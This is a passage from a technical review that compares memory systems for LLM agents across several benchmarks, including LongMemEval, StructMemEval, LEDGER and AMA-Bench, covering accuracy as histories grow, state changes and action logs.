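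Three sizes of Qwen3 used six memory systems. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and the agent had searched its memory no more than twice. Shao and colleagues call this measure Pass@2, which is unrelated to pass@k and pass^k. The systems were:

- **OpenClaw** stores blocks of text, and one search returns the best matches.
- **MemOS-text** also stores pieces of text, but merges and maintains them.
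- **Mem0** stores separate memory items that the agent can search repeatedly.
- **MemOS-Tree** arranges its notes in a tree, which the agent sees as a single layer.
- **HippoRAG** links passages, facts and named things in a graph, and one search returns the best pieces of text.
- **LiCoMemory** keeps a layered graph of things and their relations, linked to the original text, and the agent can search repeatedly.

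The table shows each system's success rate with no irrelevant sessions and with 400. The rates for the first four systems are calculated from the failure rates that Shao and colleagues report.

| Memory | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% → 45.5% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 74.0% → 69.5% |
| MemOS-text | 51.6% → 2.4% | 41.6% → 2.8% | 39.0% → 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 43.6% → 13.0% | 37.6% → 7.0% | 23.2% → 16.8% |
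| MemOS-Tree | 41.0% → 1.6% | 42.0% → 2.4% | 68.4% → 26.6% |
| HippoRAG | 78.2% → 58.2% | 82.6% → 63.5% | 84.8% → 68.8% |
| LiCoMemory | 53.5% → 52.2% | 78.6% → 78.5% | 81.4% → 80.1% |

HippoRAG lost 20.0, 19.1 and 16.0 points with the three models. Shao and colleagues set 70% as the minimum acceptable success rate. HippoRAG fell below it after 100 added sessions with the two smaller models and after 300 with the largest. LiCoMemory stayed above 70% throughout with the two larger models but was below it from the start with the smallest.

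With Qwen3-235B, HippoRAG scored three points higher than LiCoMemory when the history contained only the relevant sessions, but eleven points lower once the history had grown. A test that used only the relevant sessions would therefore have favoured HippoRAG, even though it did worse with the longer history.

### Wrong answers and too many searches

Shao and colleagues divide failures into runs that gave a wrong answer within two searches and runs that needed more than two searches. The second kind counts as a failure even if the final answer is correct.

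All of HippoRAG's failures were wrong answers, because it lets the agent search only once per question. With Qwen3-8B, the rate of wrong answers rose from 21.8% to 41.8%. The evidence was still in the store, but each search returned a fixed number of passages while the number of other passages in the store grew. This differs from the cliff in the earlier mathematical model, where retrieval fails because an answer depends on more facts than one search can return. Here one or two sessions were enough to answer the question, but similar sessions could displace them from the results.

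OpenClaw failed in much the same way. At 400 added sessions, the smallest model gave a wrong answer within two searches in 54.5% of runs, the middle model in 42.0% and the largest in 27.5%. No more than 3% of runs used too many searches. These figures do not show whether the search returned the wrong text or the model misread the right text.

With Mem0, the type of failure depended on the model. At 400 added sessions, Qwen3-8B stopped within two searches and gave a wrong answer based on the wrong memory in 85.6% of runs. The larger models tended to search too long, searching more than twice in 83.6% and 79.2% of runs. Better search results might help in both cases, but a rule about when to stop would help only the larger models.

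LiCoMemory's results show most clearly how much the model's skill at searching matters. At 400 added sessions, Qwen3-8B exceeded the search limit in 38.6% of runs, Qwen3-32B in 15.7% and Qwen3-235B in 2.0%. The growth of the store had little to do with this, since Qwen3-8B already exceeded the limit in 37.2% of runs when the memory contained only the relevant sessions.

### How the call limit affects the verdict

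A limit of two searches is a choice, and the better system for Qwen3-8B depends on it. With 400 irrelevant sessions, the success rates were:

| Searches allowed | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| No limit | 58.2% | 63.1% |

A higher search limit doesn't help HippoRAG, which searches only once. LiCoMemory overtakes it when the limit is between three and five searches, but still doesn't reach 70%. With the two larger models, the limit makes little difference to the comparison because LiCoMemory is already well ahead at a limit of two.

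Allowing more searches cannot make up for a memory that returns the wrong material. When Shao and colleagues raised the limit for MemOS-Tree from two searches to six, success rose from 1.6% to 1.8% with Qwen3-8B and from 26.6% to 37.8% with Qwen3-235B.

Shao and colleagues applied these limits after the runs had finished, so the agents could not adapt to them. This matters because a cap in force during a run can change how often an agent succeeds within two searches, as another check showed. In earlier runs with LiCoMemory, a lower cap on steps had limited Qwen3-8B to two searches, and it answered 61.5% of questions correctly on average across the five history sizes. They then raised the cap to six steps and reran every question on which it had searched exactly twice. Its success within two searches fell to 52.8%, while its overall accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, so most of the extra searching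 brought no benefit.

A product that stopped Qwen3-8B after two searches would therefore do better with LiCoMemory than the main results suggest, and at 400 added sessions it would perhaps do better than with HippoRAG. The larger models hardly needed such a limit. Under the same change, success within two searches fell from 80.0% to 78.2% for Qwen3-32B and stayed at about 81% for Qwen3-235B.

The limit also applies only to the number of searches the agent makes, not to the work a graph system does to carry out each search or the work of building the memory.

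### Longer sessions instead of more sessions

Shao and colleagues added sessions without lengthening the existing ones. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) instead joined LongMemEval sessions, reducing the average history from 47.7 short sessions to 5.5 long ones. Average session length rose from about 2,300 tokens to 20,000, but the total stayed at about 110,000, so any loss of accuracy came from how the text was divided.

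Mem0 and a similar system, MemU, wrote fewer and less informative entries as the sessions grew, and accuracy dropped. Both systems use a language model to rewrite each session into memory entries, and in a longer session the model has to condense more unrelated material at once. These are write errors, so better search cannot repair them. Splitting long sessions beforehand might prevent some of these errors, but it could also separate a remark from the context that explains it.

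### What the structure does not decide

Organising a memory does not by itself make the curve flat. HippoRAG and LiCoMemory both use graphs, yet one declined steeply and the other barely at all. MemOS-Tree's success nearly vanished with the two smaller models. OpenClaw's plain blocks of text lost 12.5, 5.5 and 4.5 points, less than HippoRAG's graph lost with each model. With the largest model, OpenClaw ended level with HippoRAG, although it had started eleven points lower. (Shao and colleagues tested OpenClaw on only 200 questions, so each of its success rates has a margin of error of up to seven points.)

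LiCoMemory's results are good evidence that a structured memory can stay reliable while its store grows more than 200-fold. They don't show that the graph is the reason, because LiCoMemory also reorders results by time and meaning and lets the agent search again, and Shao and colleagues did not test these features separately. They also did not compare LiCoMemory with full context, which would not have fitted into any of the three models' windows at the largest size.

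The difference between the two graph systems also disappears on LoCoMo, another test built from long conversations. With 400 irrelevant sessions added, HippoRAG lost between 0.7 and 2.8 points and LiCoMemory between 1.1 and 3.2, all well within the margins of error. So a steep decline on one set of conversations may not occur on another. The advantage of structure over raw text is also uncertain, since *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) found no consistent benefit in six memory systems.

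The model that operates the memory matters as much as the memory's design. At 400 added sessions, replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B raised LiCoMemory's success rate by 26 percentage points. Replacing HippoRAG with LiCoMemory raised the success rate by 15 points with Qwen3-32B but lowered it by six with Qwen3-8B. With the smallest model, LiCoMemory's success rate barely changed as sessions were added, but it was only about 53%. The larger model mainly raised that rate.

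## Experiments that add state changes

The irrelevant sessions in Shao and colleagues' experiment never changed the correct answer. In real jobs, some of the new text changes the answer, and the agent must then tell the current value from all the earlier ones.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) measured this difficulty without any memory system. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "tools: plunger" followed later by "tools: hammer", and asked for the latest value of each. As the number of values per label rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly logarithmically, dropping by about the same number of points with each doubling. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right label. Accuracy also fell when the number of competing values rose but the input stayed the same length, so length alone can't explain the decline. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger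 models, but a larger context window made no significant difference, and telling models to ignore earlier values barely helped.

Those models date from 2025 or before. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) later compared 39 models and found that, in every model, old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

A table that overwrites old values removes this competition, since it holds only one value per label even after 400 updates. Structured memory should therefore help more with changing facts than with irrelevant text, if the agent records each change correctly.

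### Tasks that reward good notes

The most direct test of that idea is StructMemEval, which Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*. They released it in February 2026 and later added newer models. Its 207 scenarios are easy for someone who keeps suitable notes and very hard for someone who doesn't:

- **Family and company trees** (90 scenarios). Each message states one relation, such as who is whose stepdaughter. After 10 to 250 such messages, the agent must work out how two people ten links apart are connected.
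- **State tracking** (42 scenarios). A user's circumstances change up to five times, for example through moves to other cities, and the answer depends on all the changes.
- **Settling debts** (45 scenarios). Friends pay for one another, with unrelated messages in between, and the agent must work out who owes whom once circular debts cancel out.
- **Preference statistics** (30 scenarios). A user comments on films, books and music over a long period, then asks, for instance, which of two genres they watched more.

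A judge model checks only the final answers, so an agent may organise its notes in any way that works.

The simplest memory agent in the test, mem-agent, keeps notes in plain-text markdown files, and the model reads and edits them by writing short pieces of code. Shutova and colleagues cleared its conversation history after every message, so it had to answer from the files. They compared it with Mem0 and with a similarity search that fetched ten messages.

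### Two ways to record a neighbour

In one scenario, a user lives in Bali, where their neighbours are Franz and Elif, and has another neighbour, Marie, in Montreal. The user writes that they are moving to Montreal and then asks who their neighbours are now, to which the answer is Marie.

A search for "neighbour" can return messages about all three people, because each has been a neighbour somewhere. The message about the move mentions no neighbours, so it may rank too low for the search to return it. Shutova and colleagues report that retrieval often includes neighbours from the wrong period, even when the question specifies the period.

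An agent with notes can fail too, depending on how it arranges them:

| | A label on each person | Neighbours listed by city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes before the move | User: lives in Bali. Franz: neighbour. Elif: neighbour. Marie: neighbour. | User: lives in Bali. Bali neighbours: Franz, Elif. Montreal neighbours: Marie. |
| Edit after the move | User: lives in Montreal. | User: lives in Montreal. |
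| Answer | Franz, Elif and Marie | Marie |

When the user moves, the agent makes the same edit in both cases. With the first layout, it also has to correct the other files, because whether someone is a neighbour depends on where the user lives. The second layout records where each person lives, which the user's move doesn't affect. Database designers avoid the same problem by storing each fact once and computing whatever depends on it. A poor layout requires more writes for each change, which raises the chance of a write error.

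### Accuracy as changes accumulate

Shutova and colleagues break down the state-tracking results by number of state changes for two older models. Each figure covers only seven scenarios, so one scenario moves it by 14 percentage points. The table pools the scenarios into two groups of 21, but the margins of error are still about 20 points.

| Model | Memory | 0–2 changes | 3–5 changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
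| GPT-4o-mini | Retrieval of 20 messages | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mem0 | 52% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Markdown notes | 67% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieval of 20 messages | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mem0 | 71% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Markdown notes | 76% | 52% |

Retrieval collapsed with both models, while markdown notes lost only about 20 points with each. Mem0 held up as well as the notes with Gemini 2.5 Pro but collapsed with GPT-4o-mini, so a memory system doesn't slow the decline if the model can't use it. In scenarios with no state changes, retrieval solved one or two more of the seven scenarios than markdown notes did. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, retrieval again solved small problems reliably but failed quickly as they grew, while both memory agents scored lower on small problems but declined more slowly.

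These conversations are short. Those with five changes average about 52 messages, half from the user, so 20 messages would be over a third of the chat. But fetching 20 messages instead of 5 hardly helped after three or more changes. The difficulty seems to be combining the right messages in the right order. Shutova and colleagues report no result for giving the model the whole chat, which would have been an obvious comparison.

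On debts, however, search size mattered a lot. The next table shows Gemini 3 Pro's success on 15 scenarios at each size.

| Payments | Retrieval of 10 messages | Retrieval of 20 messages | Markdown notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 20 | 20% | 73% | 67% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

This is close to the cliff that the earlier model predicts when an answer depends on more records than a search returns. (Retrieving 10 messages succeeded at 20 payments only in chats where half the messages were irrelevant, which suggests that the payment counts may include irrelevant messages.) Doubling the number of messages returned moved the cliff, and a search that returned 100 would presumably move it beyond the range of this test. The collapse on debts therefore results mostly from the search limit that Shutova and colleagues chose.

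With Markdown notes, scores still fall as tasks grow more complex, but they don't drop suddenly. The scores are roughly the 74%, 54% and 22% that would result from an uncorrected error in 3% of payments.

### The longest scenarios

Shutova and colleagues recommend a main set of 51 scenarios for future comparisons, the longest in each category. All the systems below used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Memory | State tracking | Trees | Debts | Preferences | Average |
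| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval of 10 messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 6% |
| EMem | 29% | 57% | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| EMem with a graph | 36% | 55% | 0% | 14% | 26% |
| Mem0 | 29% | 72% | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 0% | 72% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Markdown notes | 84% | 98% | 16% | 37% | 59% |

EMem, a stronger retrieval system, rewrites the chat as short statements before searching it. It matched Mem0 on state tracking, and its average score was within five points of Mem0's. Much of the gap between Mem0 and plain retrieval may therefore be due to a weak baseline.

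Adding a graph to Mem0 brought no clear benefit. Its score on trees stayed at 72%, even though a family tree is a graph, and its score on state tracking fell from 29% to zero, a drop of about four scenarios. The markdown agent had no built-in structure beyond files and links, but it could choose a different layout for each task, which may be why it did best. Shutova and colleagues left every system at its default settings and warn against using such results to rank products.

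Newer models did worse with the same markdown notes. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 50%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 47%, GPT-5.5 35% and Claude Opus 4.7 27%, each in a single run. Opus 4.7 scored 79% on state tracking but only 30% on trees, so it may have had trouble with this harness rather than with organising information in general. Some errors had little to do with notes. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro recommended cafés and bookshops in Seattle when asked to suggest a Saturday plan for where the user now lived, although the user had moved to Lisbon.

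### Choosing a layout and keeping it up

An agent may fail because it chooses a poor layout for its notes or because it can't maintain a good one. To tell these causes apart, Shutova and colleagues gave the agents a hint describing how a person would organise notes for the task. If the hint fixes the failure, the cause was the agent's choice of layout.

The hints made the biggest difference on state tracking, where the same pooling gives:

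| Model | Memory | 0–2 changes, no hint | 0–2 changes, hint | 3–5 changes, no hint | 3–5 changes, hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mem0 | 52% | 57% | 5% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Markdown notes | 67% | 81% | 48% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mem0 | 71% | 71% | 52% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Markdown notes | 76% | 76% | 52% | 81% |

With hints, scores for three of the four combinations no longer fell as changes accumulated. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hint had no effect on the easier scenarios and added about 30 to 40 points on the harder ones. Each figure comes from only 21 scenarios, but this is the best evidence in StructMemEval that structure can flatten the curve. It also suggests that layout matters more than the choice of product.

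Some of the hints are detailed. The one for trees tells the agent to create one file per person and record each link in both files, and it includes working code and a search procedure. A developer who knows the agent's task could supply similar instructions, but a general assistant has to recognise by itself that it needs a layout. Shutova and colleagues found that newer models follow hints better but still often organise their notes badly without them.

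The hints helped much less on debts. At 50 payments, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 15 scenarios without the hint and five with it. These counts come from the individual results, which don't match the averages printed in the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved none of the main debt scenarios even with the hint.

### Skipped, doubled and invented payments

The agents usually chose a sensible table for debts and did the arithmetic correctly. Their main problem was recording payments incorrectly, most often by skipping them. In one scenario, the agent entered Bob's €18 payment for drinks twice, once as drinks and again as beers at the pub. It also recorded that Alice had bought Bob a sandwich for €15, although no message mentioned a sandwich.

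Such errors are rare for any one message, but a single error usually makes the final settlement wrong. In a family tree, a missing link matters only if the question depends on it. This difference probably explains why the same agent scored 98% on trees and 16% on debts. Even a model that reads the whole chat can make these errors. When Shutova and colleagues used such a model to work out the correct settlements, it sometimes invented payments, so they gave it calculation tools and checked the results by hand.

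*TRUSTMEM* (2026) also found that omissions were the most common write error. Even for the paper's best method, a judge model found something missing in 8.08% of memory updates, something distorted in 0.14% and something invented in 0.01%. Each update covered a block of text that could contain several facts, so these are error rates per update, not per fact.

Errors can also build up when an agent keeps rewriting its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that condense past experience into general lessons. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the problems it had drawn its lessons from. Each update started from the previous version, so small mistakes in grouping and generalising compounded. A ledger that adds dated entries without changing old ones avoids this damage.

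### A ledger governed by fixed rules

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, compared such a record with full context as facts changed. Their test simulates a coding assistant that has to remember facts such as which database a service uses. A language model extracts facts from each session, but ordinary code decides what to do with them:

1. If a user says that the payments service runs version 14 of a database program, the code opens an entry.
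2. If an old document gives version 12, the code files that value as disputed and never uses it in an answer, because it trusts documents less than users.
3. If a migration log reports version 16, the code closes the old entry with a date and opens a new one.
4. If the user asks the assistant to forget the database, the code erases all the values.

Over 540 simulated days, the history grew from about 600 tokens to 4,400. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 70.5% with full context, from 88.0% to 66.5% with a keyword search that fetched five passages, and from 78.3% to between 56% and 63% with Mem0. With the ledger, accuracy stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%. With a second version, which searches the original text when the ledger has no answer, it stayed between 89.7% and 96.2%.

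This shows flattening more clearly than StructMemEval does, because full context and the ledger started at similar levels and only full context declined. Even the longest history was short for a modern model, so the decline probably came mostly from outdated and contradictory values. By the end, the input contained at least one such value for 55% of questions with full context, compared with 1–3% with the ledger.

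The test favours the ledger in one respect, because Islam and colleagues wrote the scenarios and the ledger together on the assumption that users are more reliable than documents. In a smaller version of the test, full context produced correct answers to only 31 of the 67 questions in which a less trusted source contradicted the correct value, while the ledger produced 62. The ledger would fail if a correct new document contradicted an outdated remark by the user. The answering model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model's accuracy might also decline less with full context.

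Keeping closed entries helped the ledger answer questions about earlier dates. It answered 69 of 93, compared with 74 for full context and 27 for Mem0, which overwrites old values. Of the ledger's 47 wrong answers in the smaller test, none came from the fixed rules and most came from the language model, which failed to match the question to the right entry in 20 cases and missed the first mention of a fact in 16.

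### Changes with knock-on effects

A new fact can also undermine an older one without directly contradicting it. An agent may plan a review for 3pm on Friday because the user is free that afternoon. If the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, a ledger that only replaces contradicted values will mark the user as busy but leave the review in place.

In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a memory called StateGraph that records which facts depend on which. For each possible link, it uses a language model to judge whether the second fact would still hold if the first were false. When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the links and withdraws any dependent fact that has no other support.

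The table shows how well each system identified the facts that a change had undermined. The score, F1, combines the share of affected facts that a system found with the share of its choices that were right. Depth is the number of links between the change and the most distant affected fact.

| Memory | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 20.8% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
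| Mem0 | 65.1% | 47.2% | 30.8% |
| Full context | 72.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% |

StateGraph lost about 8 points from the shallowest cases to the deepest, while full context lost 30. StateGraph's links seem to explain its smaller drop, because its score on the deepest cases fell to 17.9% when the researchers stopped it from following them. But each depth has only 10 to 15 cases, which the researchers wrote themselves, and they no longer know how many runs went into each result. The scores also cover only which notes an agent should revise, not whether it then completes a job.

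Following dependencies too eagerly can do harm. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on each link, the share of facts that StateGraph withdrew wrongly rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*. Their system, StateMem, marks every fact that depends on a changed one as possibly outdated. They tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on conversations of about 165 turns and about 600 turns:

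| Memory | Short conversations | Long conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Similarity search | 16.8% | 25.8% |
| StateMem | 41.1% | 29.5% |
| StateMem without dependency marking | 40.0% | 33.3% |

StateMem was the most accurate of the three methods at both lengths, but its lead over similarity search shrank from 24 points in the shorter conversations to 4 in the long ones. It improved accuracy without reducing the decline as conversations grew longer. The long conversations had different questions, so comparing the columns doesn't precisely measure how accuracy changes with length. Part of StateMem's drop came from marking facts as doubtful when they were still valid.

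### Answers that no message states

*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against memory products on changing data. To answer its 1,503 questions, an agent must work out results from several records, such as how many of Vera's business trips went outside her home country. When a hotel in her home country replaces a booking abroad, the answer drops from three to two, although the new record doesn't include the number of trips.

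Four memory systems, including Mem0 and the graph-based Cognee, answered between 30.4% and 48.3% of the questions correctly. BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by shared keywords, reached 58.3%. Accuracy was 79.8% when the model received the full context and 96.0% when it was given the evidence needed for each question (oracle evidence). All these tests used GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong 2026 model, with reasoning turned off. On a subset of 400 questions, turning reasoning on raised full-context accuracy from 80.0% to 93.3%.

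The memory systems' accuracy fell from 73–93% on questions that depended on one record to 15–27% on those that depended on ten or more. The systems also often failed to keep answers current. When a new record stated the new answer, they updated a previously correct answer 82.4% of the time. When the change was only implied, they did so 41.1% of the time, compared with 63.1% for searches of the original text. The 82.4% figure is based on only 18 changes, and the 41.1% figure on 88.

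BM25 led partly because it gave the model more text. When Gao and colleagues allowed each system 16,000 tokens per question, BM25 and Mem0 nearly tied, at 78.75% and 77.25%. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) also found a simple retrieval system competitive with memory products on tests that include MEME, a set of questions about changing and interdependent facts.

These results are compatible with the findings for LEDGER and StateGraph, because the four products work differently. Gao and colleagues attribute the missed updates to facts stored without a record of what they depend on. They did not test StateGraph, which does record these dependencies, so nobody knows whether its curve would stay flat on questions that depend on ten or more records.

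For most of their wrong answers, the products could return a needed fact when asked for it directly but did not retrieve it for the larger question. When Gao and colleagues split each question into smaller ones and combined the system's own answers, accuracy rose by up to 30 points. They supplied the correct split for each question, so an agent that had to find it alone would probably gain less. LightMem, which had lost many facts while building its memory, corrected only 9% of its wrong answers this way, compared with 33–52% for the other three products.

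## Memory built from an agent's own action log

When an agent's history is a log of its own actions, most memory systems do worse than a model that reads the whole log. Zhao and colleagues found this with AMA-Bench, which they released in February 2026. They asked Qwen3-32B questions about real logs, either with the full log in context or with one of 15 retrieval and memory systems from other developers. Full context beat all 15, and only the researchers' own system, AMA-Agent, beat full context. The table shows some of the results.

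| Memory | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| AMA-Agent | 57.2% |
| Full context | 51.8% |
| EMem | 46.1% |
| HippoRAG2 | 44.8% |
| Similarity search | 42.3% |
| BM25 keyword search | 34.4% |
| GraphRAG | 32.6% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% |

HippoRAG2 and GraphRAG both build graphs, and HippoRAG2 is a version of the graph system whose performance fell when Shao and colleagues added sessions. The choice of memory mattered more than model size. Moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised accuracy by about four points on average, while accuracy differed by up to 45 points between memory designs.

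### What an action log contains

An action log alternates between the agent's commands and the machine's output, such as web pages, tables, error messages and lists of objects in a room. Unlike a conversation, it contains little filler, and each state results from earlier actions.

In one AMA-Bench log, an agent has to star the eight most popular projects on a code-hosting site. At step 14 it types a new search into a box without clearing the old search, and at step 15 the page title contains "most starred repositoriesstars". One benchmark question is when this text first appeared and which action caused it. A note that the agent "searched for popular projects" would be accurate but wouldn't contain the answer.

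Mem0, which rewrites text as separate facts, is an extreme case. It extracted four facts from a man's three-sentence self-introduction but none from 15 steps of an agent searching a bathroom, although the log recorded where things were, such as a soap bottle on the toilet. Zhao and colleagues found that Mem0 did better on logs when they skipped this extraction and stored the raw text.

AMA-Bench has 208 real logs from six domains: websites, database queries, software engineering, games, household tasks in a text-based world and open-ended research questions. Researchers wrote 12 questions about each log, 2,496 in total. The questions cover what happened at a certain step, what made an action possible, how a state changed and what a long stretch of work amounted to. Each question concerns a single log, so the test doesn't cover knowledge that an agent gathers over many jobs, as *LongMemEval-V2*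 (2026) points out.

A further 1,200 questions concern generated logs, with 240 at each of five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. These logs come from BabyAI, in which an agent moves objects between rooms on a grid, and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Qwen3-32B also grades the answers. Its grades matched those of human graders on 93% of a sample of 300.

### Losses at writing and at reading

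Zhao and colleagues tested where memory systems lose information using BabyAI logs, for which software can identify exactly which steps contain the answer. They gave the model the original text of those steps, then the memory's version of the same steps, and finally only what the complete system retrieved.

| Memory | Original steps | Memory's version of those steps | Complete system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
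| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

MemoryBank, which stores summaries, lost 19 points at writing and one at retrieval. HippoRAG2 lost nine points at writing and 16 at retrieval. Better retrieval could therefore help HippoRAG2 considerably but would barely help MemoryBank.

The model answered only 46% of the questions correctly when it had exactly the right text, so a perfect memory would not have been enough for more than half of them. Neither kind of loss explains this result. Some of the questions are probably faulty. One published example asks which object went out of view, and its official answer is "Walls border the area", which is part of the environment's description.

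### The causality graph

AMA-Agent tries to reduce both losses. It builds what Zhao and colleagues call a causality graph and searches it as follows:

1. For each step, a language model reads the observation before the action, the action itself and the observation after it. It writes down the relevant states and objects, and which states depend on which.
2. The system turns these into a graph. One-way links run from a state to the states it led to, and two-way links connect states with objects.
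3. An embedding model indexes the graph's entries for similarity search.
4. When a question arrives, the system fetches the five most similar entries, and the model judges whether they are enough to answer it.
5. If they are not, the model either follows links to neighbouring entries or writes a short program that searches the log for keywords and counts matches.

In an adventure game, for example, a search for "basement" may miss the step where the agent picked up the key. A link from the key to the door it unlocked would lead to that step.

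Based on the published prompts, AMA-Agent's memory resembles indexed notes kept alongside the original log. The model summarises the important steps and copies commands, names and numbers word for word. To search the graph, it requests steps by number and a few steps before or after them. Counting questions always go to a program that reads the complete original log. AMA-Agent can therefore recover details that its notes omit.

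The system's accuracy fell from 57% to 43% when a plain similarity index of the log replaced the graph, and to 44% without the search tools. Replacing the graph reduced accuracy most on tracking changes (from 53% to 36%), while removing the tools reduced it most on condensing long stretches of work (from 47% to 31%).

This test doesn't show that the causal links helped, because removing the graph also removed the notes. In a sample of 200 questions, AMA-Agent followed links in only 10%, yet the graph seemed to add 14 points, so some of the gain probably came from the notes. Testing a version with the notes but no links would have shown whether the links helped.

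### Longer logs

On the generated logs, accuracy with the full log in context was competitive up to 32,000 tokens and then fell steeply, while AMA-Agent stayed accurate up to 128,000. The models' context windows explain much of this apparent flattening of the curve.

In this test, Qwen3-32B had a window of 32,768 tokens, of which Zhao and colleagues reserved about 4,000 for the answer. They cut the middle out of any log that didn't fit. The model saw only about 22% of a 128,000-token log, split evenly between the beginning and the end. About 80% of the evidence in the generated logs lies in the middle 60%, so the model never saw most of it. The steep fall is therefore mainly due to missing text. A model with a window of a million tokens would avoid this steep fall, although its performance might still decline more gradually.

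*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The paper's Trajectory Memory method keeps the whole log and, once it has the question, selects up to 26,000 tokens of original text for the model to read in order. The researchers compared it with full context on 630 AMA-Bench questions, using five models. Selection changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +5.5 points, depending on the model, when the log fitted into the available space, and raised it by between 8.7 and 15.0 points when the log did not fit.

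In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested four ways for an agent to keep working once its context window is full. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately for each method and fed it 189 of the real logs in pieces, revealing the questions only at the end. One method, GrepMem, summarises old text but also keeps the complete log, which the model can search for exact words and patterns.

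| Method | Logs up to 32,000 tokens | Logs of 32,000–128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries | 48.2% | 39.4% |
| Hiding old observations | 48.3% | 38.3% |
| Notepad with searchable archive | 47.9% | 40.6% |
| GrepMem | 48.3% | 41.7% |

All four methods lost between 6.6 and 10.0 points on the longer logs. GrepMem declined least, but its lead over summaries was not statistically significant. The longer logs also come largely from different kinds of work than the shorter ones, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

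The same four methods differed widely on ContextBench, whose questions require exact values and counts from streams of up to 968,000 tokens. GrepMem scored 97% on questions about stored values and 95% on those about service logs, while summaries scored 14% and 7%. A summary can preserve the causes and changes of state that many AMA-Bench questions cover, but it is unlikely to contain one particular value out of thousands.

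### Whether better recall finishes more tasks

An agent may answer questions about its log correctly and still fail at its task. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents that answer better also do better at their tasks by giving a Qwen3-32B agent different memories while it played TextWorld games and wrote database queries for Spider2, a test based on business databases.

| Memory | TextWorld: questions | TextWorld: tasks completed | Spider2: questions | Spider2: tasks completed |
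| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMA-Agent | 40.4% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 26.2% |
| Full context | 33.0% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 23.5% |
| HippoRAG | 11.6% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 23.8% |
| Similarity search | 13.9% | 37.5% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Mem0 | 11.8% | 30.0% | 12.9% | 15.6% |

Systems with better recall generally completed more tasks, but the gains were much smaller on Spider2. AMA-Agent correctly answered 44.5 percentage points more of the questions there than Mem0 but completed only 10.6 points more of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures presumably had other causes, such as a poor understanding of the database.

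The TextWorld results also show how success changed with difficulty:

| Memory | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMA-Agent | 84% | 61% | 35% | 22% |
| Full context | 85% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Similarity search | 68% | 48% | 26% | 8% |

AMA-Agent and full context both declined steeply from the easiest level to the hardest, by 62 and 67 points respectively. If each level had 100 games, each rate would have a margin of error of up to ten points, so the five-point difference between the declines could easily be chance.

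*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. On 60 household tasks in ALFWorld, a small Qwen2.5 model succeeded 46.7% of the time with full context and 31.7% with AMA-Agent. None of the other memory systems tested beat full context. Success rose to 71.7% with hand-written rules for completing the tasks, and to 86.7% with further training of the model. The agent's main problem on these tasks was choosing its next action, which a record of its past actions could not fix.

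### Tests by other groups

Chen and colleagues also tested AMA-Agent on three of AMA-Bench's six domains, again with Qwen3-32B. Their comparison included an agent that searches the raw log with simple text commands.

| Memory | Household tasks | Websites | Database queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | 26.9% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| Agent searching the raw log | 32.2% | 37.2% | 25.5% |
| AMA-Agent | 10.0% | 31.0% | 22.9% |

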